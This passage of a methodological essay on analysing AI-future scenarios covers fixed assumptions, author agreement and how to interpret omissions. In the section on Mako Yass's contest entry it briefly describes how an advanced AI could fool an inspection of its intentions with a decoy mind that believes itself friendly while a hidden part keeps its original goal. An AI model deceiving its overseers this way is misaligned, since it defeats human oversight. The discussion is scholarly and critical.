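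Coders are likely to miss it too. An inductive coder usually creates a code after noticing that some texts have a feature and others lack it. If AI keeps improving in all five scenarios of a set, the coder has no reason to add "progress continues" to the codebook. A coder who did think of the code would mark it "present" in all five, and might then drop it because it doesn't distinguish the scenarios. If a second set includes a scenario in which progress stalls, the same code distinguishes the two sets.

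Researchers can turn this into a procedure by using each set's list of uncertainties as a checklist for the other. Suppose the scenarios in set A differ in who owns AI, and those in set B differ in how fast it improves. A coder would record the speed of improvement in every scenario in set A and the ownership of AI in every scenario in set B. If AI improves quickly throughout set A, fast improvement is one of that set's fixed assumptions, even if it is unstated.

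The procedure works only for assumptions that somebody has varied. If both sets draw on the same sources, they may share an assumption that neither checklist contains. A third set by people with a different background, such as trade unionists or farmers, would probably reveal more than another set by AI policy specialists.

A fixed assumption isn't necessarily a mistake. Clarke and Martin set out to compare AI takeovers, so it would make no sense to criticize them for leaving out good outcomes. But if a ministry used their list as its full range of AI futures, it would be treating their choice of subject as a prediction that AI will take over.

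### Agreement stated by authors and inferred by readers

Two texts from April 2025 have come to represent opposite expectations of AI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine AI automating AI research and becoming superhuman within a few years. In the essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions are slow to adapt.

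Sarma and colleagues describe three camps. *AI 2027* is their most detailed example of "scaling maximalism", the view that more computing power and AI-assisted research will lead to AGI by the early 2030s. They associate Narayanan and Kapoor with "economic skepticism", the view that even very capable AI will transform the economy slowly. The third camp thinks AGI requires new methods.

Sarma and colleagues identify three disputes that divide the camps: whether current methods can lead to AGI, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how fast it will improve after reaching human level. They describe two main positions on each of the first two disputes and three on the last, which makes twelve possible combinations, but their table lists only four camps. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 but a slow effect on the economy would be both a scaling maximalist and an economic skeptic. Coding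 each text separately on the three disputes would show where two authors differ.

Later in 2025 the two teams published a joint essay on their common ground. They agree, for instance, that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, and that AI companies should be more transparent. Both teams also expect AI to behave like a normal technology until a strong form of AGI exists, but think this would no longer hold if such AGI were developed and put to use in the near future.

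A coder who compared only the original texts could easily have missed this. Much of the dispute is about whether and when strong AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a world where it arrives soon, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe one where it doesn't. The coder would record fast change in one text and slow change in the other, and conclude that the authors contradict each other about what AI does to society. Coding the conditions attached to each claim, as suggested earlier for Amodei's essay, would have prevented part of this mistake, but authors seldom explain at length what they would expect if their main assumption were wrong.

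Authors can also correct a reader's mistakes. Clarke and Martin warned that they might have misread other people's scenarios, and asked for corrections. They had linked a report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to only one of the seven scenarios. After another reader questioned this, Carlsmith replied that his analysis was meant to cover basically all of them. A second coder working from the same texts might not have caught the error.

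But stated agreement also has weaknesses. Authors looking for common ground will choose wording that everyone can sign, and they may interpret a phrase such as "strong AGI" differently. They also have no reason to list everything they considered and rejected, so readers can't tell whether ten shared statements came from twelve candidates, which would mean the teams nearly agree, or from a hundred, which would mean they rarely do. Finally, the joint essay records the authors' views after they talked to each other, which may differ from their views when they wrote the originals.

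Stated agreement is therefore better evidence of what the authors believe, and inferred agreement is better evidence of what their readers were told. Researchers could measure the difference between the two by asking coders who had read only the original texts to sort twenty statements, ten that both teams accept and ten that at least one team rejects. Coders who guessed would get about ten right. If they got eighteen right, the agreement was already visible in the texts. If they got twelve, most of it probably came from beliefs the authors had not written down or from their conversation.

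The *AI 2027* team published a positive vision, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. *AI 2027* traces one path that the team considered plausible, whereas *AI 2040: Plan A* assumes success, as entrants to the Future of Life Institute's contest did. Its happier story therefore isn't evidence that the team has become more optimistic.

A coder should judge changes in the team's forecast from its estimates, not from the thirteen years between the titles. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's timeline had moved from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025.

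## What can be inferred from a topic that scenarios leave out?

Much of the criticism of AI futures is about what their authors didn't write. Bareis and colleagues complain that papers on existential risk almost never discuss chips or investment. The reviewer of hopeful visions complains that writers skip the transition, and Barkett that alternatives to the executives' plans do not appear in their essays. Critics can easily go on to argue as follows:

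1. The topic matters.
2. The texts do not mention it.
3. Their authors had room and occasion to mention it.
4. Therefore the authors overlooked it.

Historians use a similar argument from silence to show that an event never happened. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) sets out three conditions that John Lange proposed for this argument in 1966. A surviving document must omit the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the author could not have overlooked the event. If a clerk meant to list every mill in a county and could not have overlooked one, a mill's absence from the list is good evidence that it didn't exist.

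Scenario writers hardly ever try to list everything that will matter, so their texts fail Lange's test of completeness. When a text omits an event, a historian who argues from silence trusts that the author would have noted it and doubts that it happened. Critics of AI futures are instead sure the omitted topic matters and doubt that the author paid attention to it. Duncan adds that even a strong argument from silence establishes only a probability.

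### Testing the premises

An author may leave a topic out of a scenario because they don't expect it to decide the outcome, even if they think people should work on it. Mako Yass's world "To Light" won first prize in the Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest, and a reader later objected that it ignored the need to reform money, democracy and industry. Yass replied that most people should perhaps keep working on such reforms, but that depicting them as a particularly important part of history "would not have been honest". A critic who calls an omitted topic important should therefore say what it is important for.

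A search can also miss a topic that is there. A coder who searched for "misinformation" might not find the story by Yass in which a community spreads a false rumor about a life-saving drug. A word count would make the opposite error with *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to Barkett, Amodei wanted to keep "sci-fi baggage", such as uploaded minds and space exploration, out of the essay. He names these topics while explaining why he avoids them, so the count would record them as present.

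Writers can have more or less room and occasion to raise a topic. The Future of Life Institute ruled out major wars and limited most answers to 250 words. Yass ran into a word limit and later published longer versions of both his stories. But the rules left some room for bad news, such as the lasting inequality in "Hall of Mirrors". If one entry raises a topic, that is good evidence that others under the same rules could have raised it. It doesn't show that they had room for every topic a critic might name, because adding one subject to a 250-word answer means dropping another.

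### What Yass kept out of his entry

In "To Light", people learn to read what an advanced AI expects to happen after its release. They might ask it whether anything like a human would still be walking around in a hundred years. If the answer is frightening enough, governments stop racing each other and cooperate.

An AI that expected the inspection could prepare for it. Yass had thought of this risk but left it out of his entry, so a critic who read only the entry might wrongly conclude that he had missed it. After becoming a finalist, he published a long appendix of doubts, including grave risks that he had noticed but "thought irresponsible to discuss in outward-facing media". One section explains how an AI could build a decoy mind that sincerely believes itself friendly, while a small hidden part keeps the original goal. Yass had no solution, and had pushed the thought aside to finish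 the entry on time.

The appendix gives other reasons for the entry's contents and omissions. Fiction left little room for technical detail, and Yass worried that readers would assume he had none. He also made some predictions he didn't believe. He has delegates agree in only a week on how to combine everyone's wishes, because he feared that predicting endless quarrels might help to cause them.

Yass realized only just before the deadline that the inspections he proposed would expose every secret technology program, not just those on AI. A reader of his entry couldn't have distinguished this oversight from the risks he left out on purpose.

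One author's appendix shows that the step from text to belief can fail, but not how often it does. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, use Bayes' rule to work out when silence is evidence. Applied to the claim that an author overlooked a topic, the rule is

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of silence if overlooked / chance of silence if considered)

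How strongly an omission suggests that authors overlooked a topic depends on how often authors who had considered it would still leave it out. If 80 percent would, the omission multiplies the odds of oversight by only 1.25 (1 / 0.8), since authors who never thought of the topic are certain to omit it. A critic who initially put the probability of oversight at 50 percent should then raise it to 56 percent. If only 10 percent would leave it out, the odds rise by a factor of 10 and the critic should move to 91 percent. Counting the scenarios that omit the topic can't show which of these figures is closer to the truth. Twenty omissions also don't count as twenty separate pieces of evidence if one contest rule kept the topic out of all the entries.

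### Four kinds of silence

Schröter and Taylor (2018), in *Exploring Silence and Absence in Discourse*, distinguish deliberate silence from absences that arise without anyone intending them. They also point out that an absence means something only if one can argue that the text could have contained something else. A coder should therefore write down the missing statement before coding it as absent. Four codes cover the main explanations:

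| Kind of silence | Example | Coding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked about | A contest entry doesn't mention religion | Check the brief or, for an essay, its stated subject. If neither raises the topic, report the text separately. Use "ruled out" if the rules forbid the topic. |
| Asked and not answered | A team answers a question about human rights with a paragraph on medicine | Quote the question and the reply. Use the code only if the reply doesn't answer any part of the question. |
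| Taken for granted | A character grumbles about next week's election, but nobody explains how democracy survived | Quote the detail and write down the assumption it requires. |
| Left out on purpose | Yass's entry doesn't discuss the decoy mind | Quote a statement in which the author explains the omission, in the text or elsewhere. |

All other omissions should be coded "unexplained". The list doesn't include "overlooked" because coders can rarely tell from the text whether a topic was overlooked. They would have coded Yass's oversight about secret programs as "unexplained" until he admitted it.

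Silence is more informative after a direct question, because the author has presumably read the question and is less likely to have overlooked the topic. It suggests that the author had no answer or didn't want to give one. Young and colleagues tested how people interpret such silences. In their first study, 325 British adults read eight short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about tax reforms. For example, when someone asked whether the reforms had made the nation richer, participants took the silence as a sign that the reforms hadn't. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member, and when the question came in a parliament where lying was illegal.

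The experiment shows how people interpret silence but not whether they interpret it correctly. It still suggests that a coder should record whether the author knew the answer, had a stake in it, and would have faced consequences for lying. A company head who ignores a legislator's question about job losses may meet all three conditions, while a contestant who skips a question about life expectancy probably meets none.

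The four codes have a precedent in *Textual silence and the discourse of homelessness* (Huckin, 2002), which identifies five types of silence in a study of American newspapers. Huckin's presuppositional silences resemble what authors take for granted, and genre-based silences resemble what a kind of text gives them no occasion to discuss. Speech-act silences convey a message in themselves, as a refusal to answer can. Huckin also separates discreet from manipulative silences, but both would count here as left out on purpose. Yass presents his omission as discreet, but a hostile reader could call it manipulative because the public saw the hopeful plan without its worst flaw. Coders should record the author's stated reason and leave the question of whether an omission was manipulative to the interpretation.

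### How a late checklist creates a gap

A researcher who reads the texts first and then lists the topics that ought to be in them will almost certainly find one that every text leaves out. Suppose there are 100 topics that a reasonable person might expect in an essay on AI's future, and each of 14 essays has a 20 percent chance of covering any given topic. The chance that all 14 miss a particular topic is then about 4 percent (0.8¹⁴), so about four of the 100 topics will be missing from every essay by luck alone. If a researcher notices one of them, adds it to a checklist and reports that "none of 14 essays mentions it", the report is true, but chance is enough to explain it.

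The wording of the list has a similar effect. Many essays might mention health care, fewer might mention elderly care, and perhaps none would mention night care for people with dementia. A critic can make any group of authors look negligent by choosing a narrow enough topic.

### Whether omissions narrow what readers imagine

Discourse analysts can reply that the author's private beliefs are irrelevant. Slemon, in *Absences and Silences in Critical Discourse Analysis*, argues that analysts should study absences as well as the dominant ideas in texts. Barkett thinks that leaving alternatives out of an influential essay makes them harder to imagine. If that is right, Yass's appendix is not a defense of his entry, because many people will have read the entry without it.

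This is a fair answer to the objection about belief, but it replaces a claim about authors with one about readers, and Barkett offers no evidence for the new claim.

The nearest evidence comes from experiments on fault trees, diagrams that sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. *Fault trees* reports that people were "quite insensitive" to what a tree left out. In one experiment, mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many had each type of fault. Some saw a full tree, and others saw one without three of its main branches. The second group should have moved all the missing cases to "all other problems", but they moved only some. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found the same effect. One explanation they tested is that people trust the tree. If trust does contribute, omissions by the head of a leading AI company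 may matter more than those by an unknown contestant.

These results make the discourse analysts' claim more plausible, but a fault tree looks complete, whereas most people know that a story about 2045 leaves things out. The mechanics also estimated how common different faults were, which is easier than inventing a form of government. None of the studies of AI futures in the earlier sections tested how omissions affect readers.

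An experiment could test whether leaving a topic out of a scenario narrows readers' thinking. It would randomly divide people into three groups. The first would read a scenario with a passage on who controls the AI, the second would read the same scenario with an equally long passage on another subject, and the third would read nothing about AI. Everyone would then list the decisions a country should make before AGI arrives. If 60 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second mentioned control of the AI, the passage might only have given people the idea. The omission narrowed readers' thinking only if the second group also mentioned control less often than the third, for example if 45 percent of the third group mentioned it. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

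### Testing one claim of neglect

Suppose a critic claims that writers who are hopeful about AGI neglect care, meaning who looks after small children and adults who can't look after themselves. In an invented set of 40 hopeful texts, 32 (80 percent) don't mention care. Five tests would show how well that figure supports the critic's claim.

The researcher first needs to draw up a checklist of topics before anyone reads the texts, preferably from an outside source. A national survey of how people spend their time might supply twelve everyday activities, including care, paid work, housework and travel. If the average activity is missing from 65 percent of the texts, the critic's figure of 80 percent for care is only 15 percentage points above average. Most of that figure would then reflect how little the texts say about daily life in general.

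The next step is to compare the scenarios with another corpus. One study in Schröter and Taylor's book compares what Spanish parties wrote about migration in 2015 with newspapers' constant coverage of it. For care, a good comparison would be 40 hopeful stories about another subject, such as life after climate change, with similar lengths and dates. If 30 of them also omit care, writers of hopeful futures tend to skip it whatever the subject. If only 18 do, the gap is specific to writing about AI, though the two briefs might still explain it.

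Texts by the same authors in another format are useful too. *Identifying textual silence in scientific research articles* compares different accounts of one geological field study, because most field results seem to disappear from published articles. The geologists knew about their results even when the articles omitted them. Similarly, an author who left care out of a contest story may have discussed it in a blog post.

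The researcher can then ask the authors, beginning with an open question about what they left out and why. Asking about care straight away would tempt them to say that they had considered it. Suppose 20 of the 32 authors reply. Eight ran out of space, five assumed that families would carry on as before, two thought care unimportant to the outcome, and five had never thought about it. Oversight then explains the omission in a quarter of the known cases. Across all 32, it could explain from 5 to 17 cases, or 16 to 53 percent, depending on why the 12 who didn't reply left care out.

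Authors may misremember or try to look thorough, so drafts and meeting notes are also worth requesting. This kind of check is rarely possible, but intelligence analysis provides an example. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1955) examined how American analysts in the Second World War inferred an opponent's intentions from propaganda. George's later book compared their inferences with German war documents, according to the CIA's review *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*.

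Finally, the researcher can run a second brief that asks about the missing topic. Existing contests show that a brief can affect which topics entrants write about. The Future of Life Institute's rules kept war out of its 2022 entries, but the winning story in Youth4Disarmament's *Sci-Fi Futures Youth Challenge* is about a three-hour war. Its author, Jord Nguyen, calls the story just one possible scenario and believes current AI models are already quite dangerous if armies use them. But different people enter different contests, which could also explain the difference, so the researcher should assign briefs at random. Half of 80 new entrants would get the original brief, and the other half would get it with two extra questions, one about care and one about travel.

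Nearly everyone given the extra questions will mention care, so instead of counting mentions, coders should record whether each answer specifies who provides care and how those people make a living. If 30 of the 40 answers do, the writers had ideas about care or could quickly form them, and the original brief probably explains much of the omission. If only 8 do, while 30 of the same 40 writers describe in equal detail how people will travel, the critic has good evidence that the writers have given care little thought.
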